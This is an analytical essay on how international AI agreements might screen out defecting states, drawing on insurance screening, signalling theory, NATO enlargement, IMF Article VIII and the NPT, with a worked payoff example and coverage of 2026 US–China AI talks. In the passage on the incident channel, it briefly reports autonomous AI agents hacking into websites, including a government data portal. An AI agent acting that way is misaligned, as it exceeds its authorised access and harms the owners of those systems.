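# Designing international AI agreements that screen out defecting states

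## Why an AI agreement has to cope with hidden intentions

In an international AI agreement, two or more states agree to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence, or to build some of it together. They could limit training, the computing-heavy process that produces an AI model, for instance by requiring outside review before any training run above a set size. They could set rules for military use, such as a ban on AI systems launching nuclear weapons. They could also pool chips, money and researchers in a joint project and share the results.

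A state that leads in AI can offer a lot in return for such promises. Much of it is compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run advanced AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage suggests offering next-generation chips, chip design tools, large-scale cloud computing and early access to the commercial benefits of AI. The leading state could also offer a share of the income, or a vote on how it develops its systems.

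Recent American policy suggests how valuable compute is. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to block that access. A government that can cut off access to compute can also offer to restore it in return for concessions.

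### Two governments behind one answer

Suppose one state has the best models and controls the supply of the best chips, and a rival is perhaps a year behind. The leader offers the rival chips and access to its models if both stop training runs above a certain size, and the rival agrees.

When a government accepts chips from the leading state in exchange for a limit on AI training, the leader cannot tell on the day of signing whether the other government intends to comply. One government may plan to keep its word as long as the leader does, using the chips in hospitals and factories and forgoing the large training run. Another may have already chosen the site for a hidden data centre. It will respect the limit wherever the leader is likely to look, and start the forbidden run once it has enough hardware.

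A state's type is what it privately wants and intends, which other states cannot observe directly. A cooperator would keep the agreement if it believed the others would, while a defector would break it for advantage even if the others kept it. Defection is any breach, open or secret, that aims at an advantage over the states that comply.

A state's type depends partly on the deal. A government could be a cooperator on nuclear launch, where it wants the same thing as everybody else, and a defector on training limits. New leadership or a technical breakthrough could also change its type after it has signed. The leader has a type too, because its rival cannot know whether the leader will keep supplying chips once the rival has let its own programme lapse.

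The rival's answer also depends on its outside option, which is what it gets by refusing, including the chance to race openly. A government that expects to win the race gives up much more by agreeing to slow down than one that expects to lose. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point in May 2026, when he said he did not think Washington and Beijing would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

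Confidence can make it easier to talk, though. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that he thought Donald Trump's belief in an American lead gave him more leeway to approve discussions. The two remarks are compatible, because talking requires a state to give up much less than accepting limits does. A state that is ahead can talk at little risk, but its lead also gives it little reason to make concessions.

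States' alternatives to an agreement also change. If Washington enforces the November chip rules, racing alone becomes less attractive to Beijing, which should make a deal look better. But the same rules may persuade Beijing that Washington intends to hold China back whatever it signs. China's Commerce Ministry has already complained that the rules violate understandings between the two presidents.

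### Ambition and fear

A state may refuse or break an agreement because it wants an advantage over the other side, or because it fears the other side will cheat while it complies. A state seeking advantage is a defector in the strict sense. One that acts only from fear is a cooperator that does not trust its partners, and it would keep the agreement if it believed they would.

From outside, an ambitious government is very hard to tell apart from one terrified of coming second. Both build secret data centres and talk about winning. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and a line in China's latest five-year plan about seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Either kind of government would talk like this.

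A state's motive matters because the concessions that may reassure a frightened state, such as chips, openness and a slower pace, also make an ambitious one more capable. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists three ways to stop a state from attacking a rival's AI programme: defending the programme, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance and reward. Reassurance suits a state that would attack because it thinks its survival is at risk. It does much less to stop a state that would attack to preserve its lead, a possibility Mueller also raises.

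Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach the most advanced AI first, copy what they can through espionage, and bet on putting it to better use. A government with that plan could willingly sign a cap on training, since the cap would not constrain it until it had caught up. Its early compliance would be real, but other states could infer little from it about what the government intended to do later.

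On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said at a discussion in Washington, "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China," according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said that the United States insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, which a nervous listener in Beijing might give more weight. Colby may well have been sincere, but Beijing cannot tell from his denial, because an American government that did plan strangulation would say the same thing.

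### Decisive strategic advantage

Both motives grow with the size of what the winner might get. At the extreme is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals without serious risk. Mueller collects the capabilities that enthusiasts expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people:

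- military and cyber power that no other state could defend against
- defences good enough to stop a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to shift the distribution of world power
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system

Any of these might do, if it worked as described.

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection, doubts that AI will deliver anything of the sort against a nuclear power. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from every outside network. A general can choose a line of attack by privately tossing a coin, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city beforehand. A disarming first strike would need a huge number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. So a state with nuclear weapons and no AGI would remain very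 dangerous to invade, and hard to coerce over anything it considered vital.

Most of Fearon's argument does not depend on AI being weak, so rapid progress since he wrote in 2025 does not by itself refute it. The argument has gaps, some of which he concedes. He is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He also accepts that AI might weaken nuclear deterrents as states deploy them now, and that rushing to repair them would create new dangers.

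Even if Fearon is right, governments act on what they believe, and Mueller's main point is that beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts do. Leaders who think a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence may strike first even if the rival is nowhere near doing so. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, sees the danger in the long period before anyone knows what the technology can do, when states are guessing at each other's capabilities as well as intentions.

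A government does not need to be confident that the other side has a hidden project to start its own. A one-in-twenty chance that such a project would end its independence could be enough. If the other side then picks up signs of the new project, it raises its own estimate, and two states that both meant to cooperate can end up in a race. The prize is also large enough to tempt some states that would have kept an agreement with lower stakes.

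### The US-China talks of 2026

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue with Washington on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In September Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. (The American text has "super intelligence" throughout, the term Trump prefers to AI.)

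The channel addresses the worry that one government could mistake an AI agent's hacking for a deliberate attack by the other. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if similar agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A working line between them might help, though much depends on the details. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

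War on the Rocks points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any means of verification or enforcement, and that neither would restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power. The article classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The Cold War model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

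Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding goes further than one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

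The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in control of military AI offers little to examine. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account said AI would remain under human control but named no limits on military systems. The Czech report also raises the question of whether one approval for a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

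In early December, Colby offered reassurance, but there was no new commitment on AI. The two militaries were still making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi were due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Florida. Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### A promise that costs nothing

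Neither type of state would have to give up anything to make the Shenzhen promise. A cooperator has no wish to let software start a war, and a defector can go on training larger models, buying chips and building AI into its forces. If the defector does want to automate some decision, it can call the operation minor or have an officer press a button, since nobody will be checking.

Clearer definitions and inspectors would help less than one might expect, because cooperators and defectors both want people to stay in charge of major attacks. A government that hopes to dominate its rivals with AI still wants to give the order itself, and does not want a machine to start a war on its own initiative. It might therefore keep its promise to leave people in charge while cheating on everything else, so even perfect compliance would do little to distinguish the two types. An observer who put the chance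 that China, or the United States, was a cooperator at 50% before Shenzhen should still put it at about 50% afterwards.

A public promise often carries some risk for a leader when it is a signed text with definite terms, because breaking it means losing face at home and abroad. The risk is much smaller with an understanding that one side's Treasury secretary described in a television interview and whose key words nobody has defined, because no one can identify a breach.

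The talks can still be useful. A hotline prevents accidental wars between defectors as well as between cooperators, and nobody has to know which states are which. War on the Rocks also suggests that a departure from shared expectations could give early warning of trouble, but in its own example the departure came after the trouble had begun. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, in 2023, the year after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

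Screening means asking states for something that a defector would mind giving much more than a cooperator would, so that their answers help reveal which states plan to defect. Letting inspectors into large data centres is an obvious candidate, since a state planning a secret training run would have to reveal its plan. But honest states would mind it too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that inspection close enough to catch cheating would also expose a state's military and economic secrets. A cooperator might therefore turn down such an offer to protect its secrets, even if it had no plan to cheat.

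## Screening: an offer that cooperators accept and defectors refuse

Insurance companies face a similar problem. A driver knows how carefully he drives, but the company does not. Asking him helps little, since everyone who wants a cheap policy will claim to be careful. The company can instead offer two policies and see which one he picks.

Suppose a careful driver has a 10% chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 30% chance. An insurer sells full cover and a cheaper policy with a $500 deductible, so the driver pays the first $500 of any damage. On average, the deductible costs the careful driver $50 a year and the careless driver $150. If the second policy is $100 cheaper, the careful driver takes it and the careless one keeps full cover. Ignoring how much drivers dislike risk, any discount between $50 and $150 would separate them. A $200 discount would attract both drivers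 and a $20 discount neither, so the insurer couldn't tell them apart.

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Rothschild and Stiglitz worked out the theory of such markets. They point out that an insurer needs to know about its customers when it sets its terms, so anything it learns after the sale comes too late. A leading state is in the same position if it discovers a rival's secret data centre after it has shipped the chips. Rothschild and Stiglitz use the term "self-selection mechanism" for a device that gets customers to reveal their risk through what they choose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Stiglitz shared, uses "screening through self-selection", now usually shortened to "screening".

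In screening, the side that lacks information offers terms that lead different types of the informed side to choose differently. This is called separation, and it lets an observer tell the types apart. In pooling, the types choose alike, as both would over the Shenzhen promise, and an observer learns nothing from the answer. An insurer gets separation by offering two policies. A state that proposes an AI agreement may need only one offer, because the other side can always refuse, and refusal serves as the second option.

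### Signalling, deterrence and monitoring

In signalling, the informed side acts first, at a cost, to show its type. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) uses education as the example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The model assumes that education teaches nothing useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers forgo education if 2 − y\* < 1, and the more productive ones reach y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so only the more productive workers get educated when y\* is between 1 and 2.

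Any level of education between 1 and 2 sorts the workers, but only because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost both groups the same, all the workers would make the same choice.

Stiglitz and Weiss (1990), in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, distinguish signalling from screening by who moves first. A government is signalling if it opens its data centres to foreign inspectors without being asked, but if it does so because the leader made inspection a condition of getting chips, the leader is screening. (Older papers can be confusing on this point. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that Stiglitz himself, in 1975, used "screening" for what economists now call signalling.) To signal, an honest state must think of something a dishonest state would not copy, whereas in screening the state making the offer must devise the test.

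Either way, the burden has to fall on defectors. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that sending a credible signal must hurt a dishonest state but need not hurt an honest one. Most gestures by which a peaceful state could reassure others leave it more exposed, so honest states are reluctant to make them. Yoder argues that this reluctance makes it easier for hostile states to pass as honest. Similarly, if an offer is so demanding that many cooperators refuse it, a defector can refuse it too without standing out.

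Deterrence leads a government that would like to cheat to hold back because it expects to lose more than it would gain. Its aims stay the same, and outsiders still cannot see them. Monitoring means watching a state's conduct after it has signed. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes mathematical models that combine the two, in which an inspector looks for a scheme of checks that would lead a state with an interest in violating a treaty to obey it. Ideally, such a state stays in the treaty and complies, whereas screening would ideally keep it from joining at all. The tools overlap, since a state that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to join in bad faith.

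Vetting also differs from screening, because it doesn't give the country a choice that would reveal anything about it. For example, a government that refuses to sell chips to any country with a record of broken treaties relies on facts that the country can no longer change.

### When a defector will refuse

Take again the leading state that offers a rival chips and access to its models in return for a cap on training. The following numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary, but they show how the parts of the offer interact:

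- The access is worth A = 10 to the rival.
- Complying costs it k = 4, which covers the training runs it gives up and the secrets that inspectors might see.
- A defector that cheats without detection gains a prize of G = 20.
- A defector that inspectors catch loses P = 40, including any access it forfeits.
- The chance that inspectors catch a cheat is q.
- The outside option u is 2 for a cooperator and 8 for a defector.

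The defector has the better outside option because it expects to do well in an open race and values the result. A cooperator gains less from racing and would prefer that nobody raced.

The cooperator has no interest in the prize, so it joins if A − k is at least its own u. Here A − k is 6 and u is 2, so it joins, and it would still join for any A of at least 6.

The defector can refuse and get u, join and comply for A − k, or join and cheat for an average of A − k + (1 − q)G − qP. It loses k even when it cheats, because to look compliant it has to let inspectors into the data centres it has declared and give up the training runs it cannot hide. The offer screens out the defector only if refusing gives it more than either complying or cheating.

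Refusing is worth 8 to the defector and complying is worth A − 4, so the defector prefers refusing to complying if A is below 12. With A at 10, cheating is worth 6 + 20(1 − q) − 40q, or 26 − 60q, which is less than 8 if the chance of detection, q, is above 0.30. In general, q has to be above (A − k − u + G)/(G + P), using the defector's value of u.

Changing only the access and the chance of detection produces four quite different results:

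| Access (A) | Chance of detection (q) | Defector refuses | Defector complies | Defector cheats | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | −4 | Cooperator joins, defector refuses |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 6 | 14 | Both join, defector cheats |
| 14 | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 0 | Both join and comply |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | −9 | Both refuse |

Only the offer in the top row separates the types. The offer with weak detection is the dangerous one because it allows mimicry, in which the defector joins and behaves like a cooperator until it would gain by cheating. At first this looks the same as the result in which both states join and comply.

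### What the window means for a designer

A designer has to keep A between 6 and 12. Below 6 the cooperator refuses the offer, and at 12 or more the defector does at least as well by joining and complying as by refusing. The whole range works only if inspectors have at least a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat. With a chance of 0.25, A has to stay below 7, and below about 0.23 no value of A works. Raising the chance above one in three does not raise the ceiling of 12, because at that point the access is valuable enough for the defector to join without cheating.

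So a more generous offer can be a worse one. A leader might be willing to give 15 to a state it knew to be a cooperator, but if it offers 15 to states whose type it does not know, defectors will accept too. Cooperators therefore get less than they would if there were no defectors. Rothschild and Stiglitz found the same in insurance, where low-risk customers get only partial cover because full cover at their price would attract high-risk customers too. The high-risk customers gain nothing from this. Spence gives a worse case, in which half the workers are of each kind and all of them would be better off if nobody used education as a signal.

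The width of the window is 12 − 6 = 6, which is the difference between the two outside options. If the cooperator and the defector both had a u of 2, no value of A would separate them, however good the inspections or heavy the penalty, because the defector would find it worth joining and complying whenever the cooperator did. Inspections and penalties make cheating unattractive, but something else has to make the defector prefer to stay out. Increasing the burden equally for both would not help, since raising k from 4 to 6 moves the window from 6–12 to 8–14 without widening it. A condition that burdens defectors more than cooperators would widen it, as would a benefit that cooperators value more.

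There is some theoretical support for the idea that defectors have the better outside option. Yoder reports that, across models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently reveal their aims early, because they would rather pursue them at once than spend time reassuring others. A moderately greedy state has more reason to hide its aims. This suggests that screening works best on the states whose ambitions are hardest to hide anyway, and less well on those willing to wait.

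A rival supplier could also undermine the offer. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, insurers compete, and a set of policies that separates two types of customer can fail when a competitor offers a single policy that both types prefer. A state that controls the supply of the best chips faces less of this risk. But if another country sold decent chips without conditions, raising the cooperator's outside option from 2 to 7, the cooperator would refuse an offer that left it with 6.

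Separating cooperators from defectors is not always worthwhile. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that low-risk customers may do better sharing a policy with high-risk customers when there are few of them to subsidise. By the same reasoning, a leader that thought nearly every state was a cooperator might offer all of them generous terms and tolerate the occasional cheat. That seems reasonable for access to medical AI, but it is much harder to defend where a single cheat could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

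### Constraining a defector without revealing it

Suppose the leader offers 14 and has a 50% chance of catching a cheat. The defector now gets 10 by complying, 8 by refusing and 0 on average by cheating, so it signs and complies. The agreement constrains the defector as the leader wanted, but the cooperator also signs and complies, so both would have the same clean record even after years of inspections.

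Not knowing whether the other state is a cooperator or a defector may harm the leader later. If the defector finds a better hiding place and the chance of detection drops to 20%, cheating becomes worth 18. The defector, unlike a cooperator in the same position, then uses the chips it got for signing to start the forbidden training run.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, get a similar result in a formal model of AI rivalry, though their model is about signalling. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack first without knowing if that state is restrained or aggressive. To reassure the rival, the state can pledge not to use its advantage against it and stake something, such as its reputation, that it would lose by breaking the pledge. If the stake is at least as large as the gain from aggression, both restrained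 and aggressive states make the pledge and keep it. The rival can then safely refrain from attacking, although it never learns which type of state it faced.

In the basic version of this model, the pledge cannot separate the two types. An aggressive state that refused to pledge would bring on a war immediately, so it does better by pledging, whatever it plans to do afterwards. Patell and Guest get separation only by assuming that the aggressive state is so worried about leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight now than keep a pledge. It must also prefer fighting now to pledging, breaking the pledge and losing the stake. The defector in the chip example makes the same two comparisons, since refusing has to beat both complying and cheating. Patell and Guest also show that a loss both types incur regardless of what they do later cannot separate them in this setting, because a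 loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would deter the restrained one too.

In the example, screening needs only slightly less inspection than constraint. The defector prefers complying to cheating once q is above G/(G + P), which is about 0.33, whereas an offer of 10 screens it out once q is above 0.30. The difference is small because inspectors have to deter the same plan in both cases, joining and cheating. A leader that cannot detect secret training runs therefore cannot rely on screening instead, unless it can make the prize smaller or the penalty larger.

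Keeping a defector out also doesn't stop it from doing harm. It is still free to race, which in the example is worth 8 to it. The leader gets a warning and keeps its chips. The leader may prefer to have the defector inside and under constraint if it expects to be able to rely on its inspectors for decades, but it has more reason to want the defector to refuse if it doubts that they will stay ahead of efforts to hide violations.

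An agreement cannot both keep a defector out and constrain it, but it can screen out one state while constraining another. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) says a treaty constrains a signatory if that state would have complied less without signing. Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not show this, because if only states that would comply anyway sign a treaty, its members will comply more than non-members even if the treaty has no effect.

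The cooperator in the example passes von Stein's test because it would race, reluctantly, without an agreement and stops with one. So the offer of 10 both screens out the defector and constrains the cooperator. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply to von Stein, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that screening and constraint go together. If breaking a treaty has serious consequences, that should deter governments that do not expect to comply from signing, and it should also constrain those that sign when they later face a temptation they had not foreseen. That seems logically right, though the two sides still disagree about how much real treaties screen and how much they constrain.

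### Where the model is weak

The example has only two types, and it assumes that defectors are the ones with good outside options. Real states could combine these traits in other ways. A cooperator that is far ahead in AI might also have a u of 8, and it would refuse the offer of 10 despite having no wish to cheat. A defector that is far behind might have a u of 2, so it would join, and would comply or cheat depending on the inspectors. An offer that leaves a complying member with 6 separates states by whether their outside option is above or below 6. It separates defectors from cooperators only if the defectors are the states with the better outside options.

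States' types also change, and Patell and Guest calculate how likely a change can be before a pledge no longer prevents an attack. If a restrained state has probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, its rival should refrain from attacking only if p is no more than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance of more than 10% is enough to make the rival attack, even if it is certain that the other state is sincere today. A change of leadership or a sudden large gain in power could easily create a risk of that size. Screening has the same limit, because a state's answer can at best reveal its type at the time it answers.

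The example treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a foreign ministry could sign in good faith while the army, or a company with friends in the army, continues a project the ministry knows nothing about. The state's answer then reflects the intentions of whoever decides whether to sign. Domestic politics may help a little. Simmons and Hopkins point out that ratifying a treaty usually means assembling a coalition that wants to constrain the government, so there is at least some support at home for complying with it. This is more reassuring when the government has to win votes in a legislature.

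The least realistic assumption is probably that the designer knows the payoffs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the same assumption in a model of when states would stick to an AI agreement. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning the race is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state will comply as long as cheating gives it less than a 74% chance of winning. Their model has no hidden types, so there is nothing to screen for. But if one state privately valued winning at 2, its threshold would fall to about 56%. If cheating gave each state a 65% chance of winning, only that state would cheat, and an outsider who did not know how much each valued winning could not tell them apart.

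Aarne and Petrie concede that their model is crude in other ways. States would presumably rather be defeated by a human rival than destroyed by AI, and cheating comes in degrees, from blocking a single inspection to running a secret data centre. Both points also apply to the chip example, where a state either cheats or does not.

Small errors about payoffs can turn a safe offer into a dangerous one. Say the leader offers 10 and its inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat, so a defector that joins and cheats gets 6.8 on average. The leader believes the defector's outside option is worth 8 and expects it to refuse, but if the true figure is 5, the defector will sign. A government that wrongly thinks its hiding place is perfect will also join, whatever the real chance of detection, and only the inspectors can then expose it.

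A designer can leave a margin for such errors by offering less. If access were worth 7, the defector would refuse even if its outside option were as low as 4, provided detection was good enough to rule out cheating. But the cooperator would gain only 1 by joining. If it placed slightly more value on the secrets inspectors might see than the leader had guessed, so that complying lowered its payoff by 6 instead of 4, it would refuse too.

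## Terms of membership and self-selection

In the example so far, complying reduces the cooperator's and the defector's payoffs by 4 each, and the offer separates them only because the defector has the better outside option. The terms of membership can also separate states if some of those terms reduce a defector's payoff more than a cooperator's.

Suppose the leader adds a condition that costs a cooperator 1 and a defector 5, so k rises to 5 for the cooperator and 9 for the defector. The cooperator now joins if A is at least 7, and the defector prefers refusing to complying if A is below 17, so the window widens from 6 to 10. The condition can also separate states with equal outside options. If refusing were worth 2 to both, an A of 10 would attract the cooperator but leave a complying defector with 1. The defector would stay out as long as inspectors had at least a 32% chance of catching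 it if it joined and cheated.

The extra burden on a defector can also make up for weak inspections, but only if the defector cannot avoid it by cheating. With A at 10 and the original outside options, the chance of detection has to be above 0.22, instead of 0.30, if the defector bears the extra burden of 5 whatever it does later. If the condition is a promise that a state can sign and ignore, a defector that plans to cheat bears no extra burden, and the chance of detection still has to be above 0.30. States should therefore have to meet the entry condition before they receive the benefits, and meeting it should make later cheating harder.

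### NATO's entry criteria

NATO set conditions of this sort for the former communist countries that wanted to join in the 1990s. Candidates had to meet democratic standards, put their armed forces under civilian control, and resolve border and ethnic disputes with their neighbours. Settling a border for good is a much greater sacrifice for a government that still hopes to recover a lost province than for one that doesn't. Kydd (2001) argues in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* that the criteria both identified the more cooperative candidates and encouraged candidates to cooperate. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999.

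In Kydd's model, NATO can decline to expand, offer a security guarantee to every candidate, or offer it only to candidates that cooperate. If the offer is unconditional, NATO cannot tell which candidates are hostile, because hostile governments want protection too. The guarantee might also make them bolder. A conditional offer gives hostile and non-hostile candidates a reason to act differently. Kydd calls the criteria a signalling device, but this is screening in the sense used here, because NATO set the terms and the candidates responded.

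Requiring states to meet conditions before they join creates a problem. Once a candidate has settled its borders, NATO could break its promise and avoid having to defend it. Kydd assumes that NATO would not, because its reputation would suffer too much. An AI leader that had promised chips to a rival would face a similar temptation once the rival had shut down its largest training cluster, and it could easily find reasons to delay delivery. A cooperator that expected such a delay would reject even modest entry conditions.

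Kydd also answers an objection from the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued that the three new members were already solid democracies, with civilian control of their armies, before enlargement was a possibility. If Reiter is right, the criteria did little to change how those countries behaved, but the criteria could still have been a good screen, since a screen only has to admit cooperators and turn others away.

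The bigger difficulty is the effect on states left outside. Enlargement built trust between NATO and its new members, but Kydd argues that it damaged trust with Russia, which had reason to see a growing and possibly hostile alliance. Any group that expands by admitting trustworthy states faces this dilemma, because building trust among members may frighten outsiders.

An AI agreement could easily run into the same dilemma. If the United States shared chips with thirty countries that accepted strict terms, those countries might well trust one another more. But China would see a bloc led by its main rival and holding a growing share of the world's compute. Even a Chinese government that would have kept a fair agreement might then start to race, which would look like proof that the bloc had been right to keep China out.

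It is hard to say how much of the later hostility between Russia and the West comes from enlargement. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO enlargement*, stress that any judgment depends on what would have happened if NATO had expanded differently or not at all. Kydd's dilemma requires only that outsiders be unsure what the group is for, so it can arise even if enlargement was not the main cause of the hostility.

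### Does signing change anything?

Reiter's objection raises the question of whether treaties in general improve their members' behavior or attract states that already behave well. Von Stein debated this with Simmons and Hopkins using much more data, on Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that sign Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as buying imports. A government running short of foreign currency may be tempted to break that promise.

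Von Stein used yearly records for up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 cases (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Much of the improvement came before signature, so this gap alone is not strong evidence that the treaty works. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before signature. The IMF generally urges a member to sign once it has lifted its restrictions, so a signature often confirmed a change the government had already made.

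An earlier study by Simmons controlled for measurable differences between states, such as economic growth and use of IMF loans. It found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein was concerned about differences that nobody can measure directly, such as how committed a government is to open markets. Von Stein's model has three equations, which estimate whether a state signs, whether signatories restrict payments and whether non-signatories do. It allows the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restricting payments.

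Among signatories, that correlation was −0.53, so whatever made a state unexpectedly likely to sign also made it unexpectedly unlikely to restrict payments. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which could be due to chance. After allowing for these influences, von Stein found that signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a state lifted them, and made almost no difference after that. On this account, Article VIII works mostly as a screen, because becoming a signatory takes enough effort and political capital to deter governments that do not expect to comply.

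Simmons and Hopkins found a serious flaw in this model. To deal with the years after signature, von Stein had included a variable that equals one only for states that have already signed. This variable predicts signature perfectly, so the statistical method cannot give reliable estimates. Simmons and Hopkins also showed that most of the fall from 27 points came from other choices, particularly how the model treats the time since a state's last restriction. One year after the last restriction, von Stein's model gave an effect of 12.9 points with the correction for hidden influences and 16.4 without it.

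For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins paired between 42 and 47 signatories with non-signatories. They matched the states on payment restrictions over the previous four years and on many other characteristics, including membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital, which they took as signs of a government's political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than the matched non-signatories to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43.

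Simmons and Hopkins's reply weakens von Stein's estimate more than the idea behind it. They acknowledge that matching assumes the paired states have no important unmeasured differences, and a hidden intention is an unmeasured difference. They also argue that a state may improve its policy because it plans to sign, in which case some of the improvement before signature is an effect of the treaty. That confidence interval is wide, which suggests that we cannot tell from the data how much the commitment adds.

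The IMF's Article VIII has two features that an AI agreement might lack. States usually had to take on the burden of compliance before the IMF would welcome their signature. The IMF also gave no direct reward for signing and no punishment for staying out, so a government that planned to break the rule had little reason to pretend it would comply. An offer of advanced chips would give such a government a strong reason to pretend. Even with Article VIII, restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after states signed.

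### Who joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, rewards its members. States without nuclear weapons promise never to seek them. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to help those states with peaceful nuclear technology and to work towards disarmament, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* explains. Members without nuclear weapons must also open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

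The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty screened out some of the states that wanted nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built them. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty and joined in 1991, after it had decided to give them up. But Iraq joined and ran a secret weapons programme, and North Korea and Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors while they were members.

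One plausible reason for the difference is that the states that stayed out had better outside options. India could pursue a weapon openly and survive the consequences. Iraq depended more on foreign suppliers, and refusing to join would have drawn attention to a programme still far from producing a bomb. In the terms of the example, Iraq was a defector with a low u and a small chance of being caught, so its best choice was to join and cheat.

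Some governments had other reasons to refuse to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina, which did not join until 1995, called it "the disarmament of the disarmed" because it let five countries keep weapons that everyone else had to renounce. Terms that look unfair can deter a proud cooperator as easily as a defector, so they make joining less attractive without better separating the two.

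Most countries gave up little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Denmark, for example, had no plan to build nuclear weapons. The same promise should have required Iraq to give up a lot, but only if Iraq kept it. Membership therefore did very little to distinguish Denmark from Iraq. The treaty now has 191 parties, and for most of them, membership adds little to what an observer would have guessed anyway.

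Easy entry also has advantages. In the case of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it brought nearly every country under inspection and made the few refusals conspicuous. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first fifty years, and that no country produced nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The treaty has a good record of constraining its members, even if it screens them badly.

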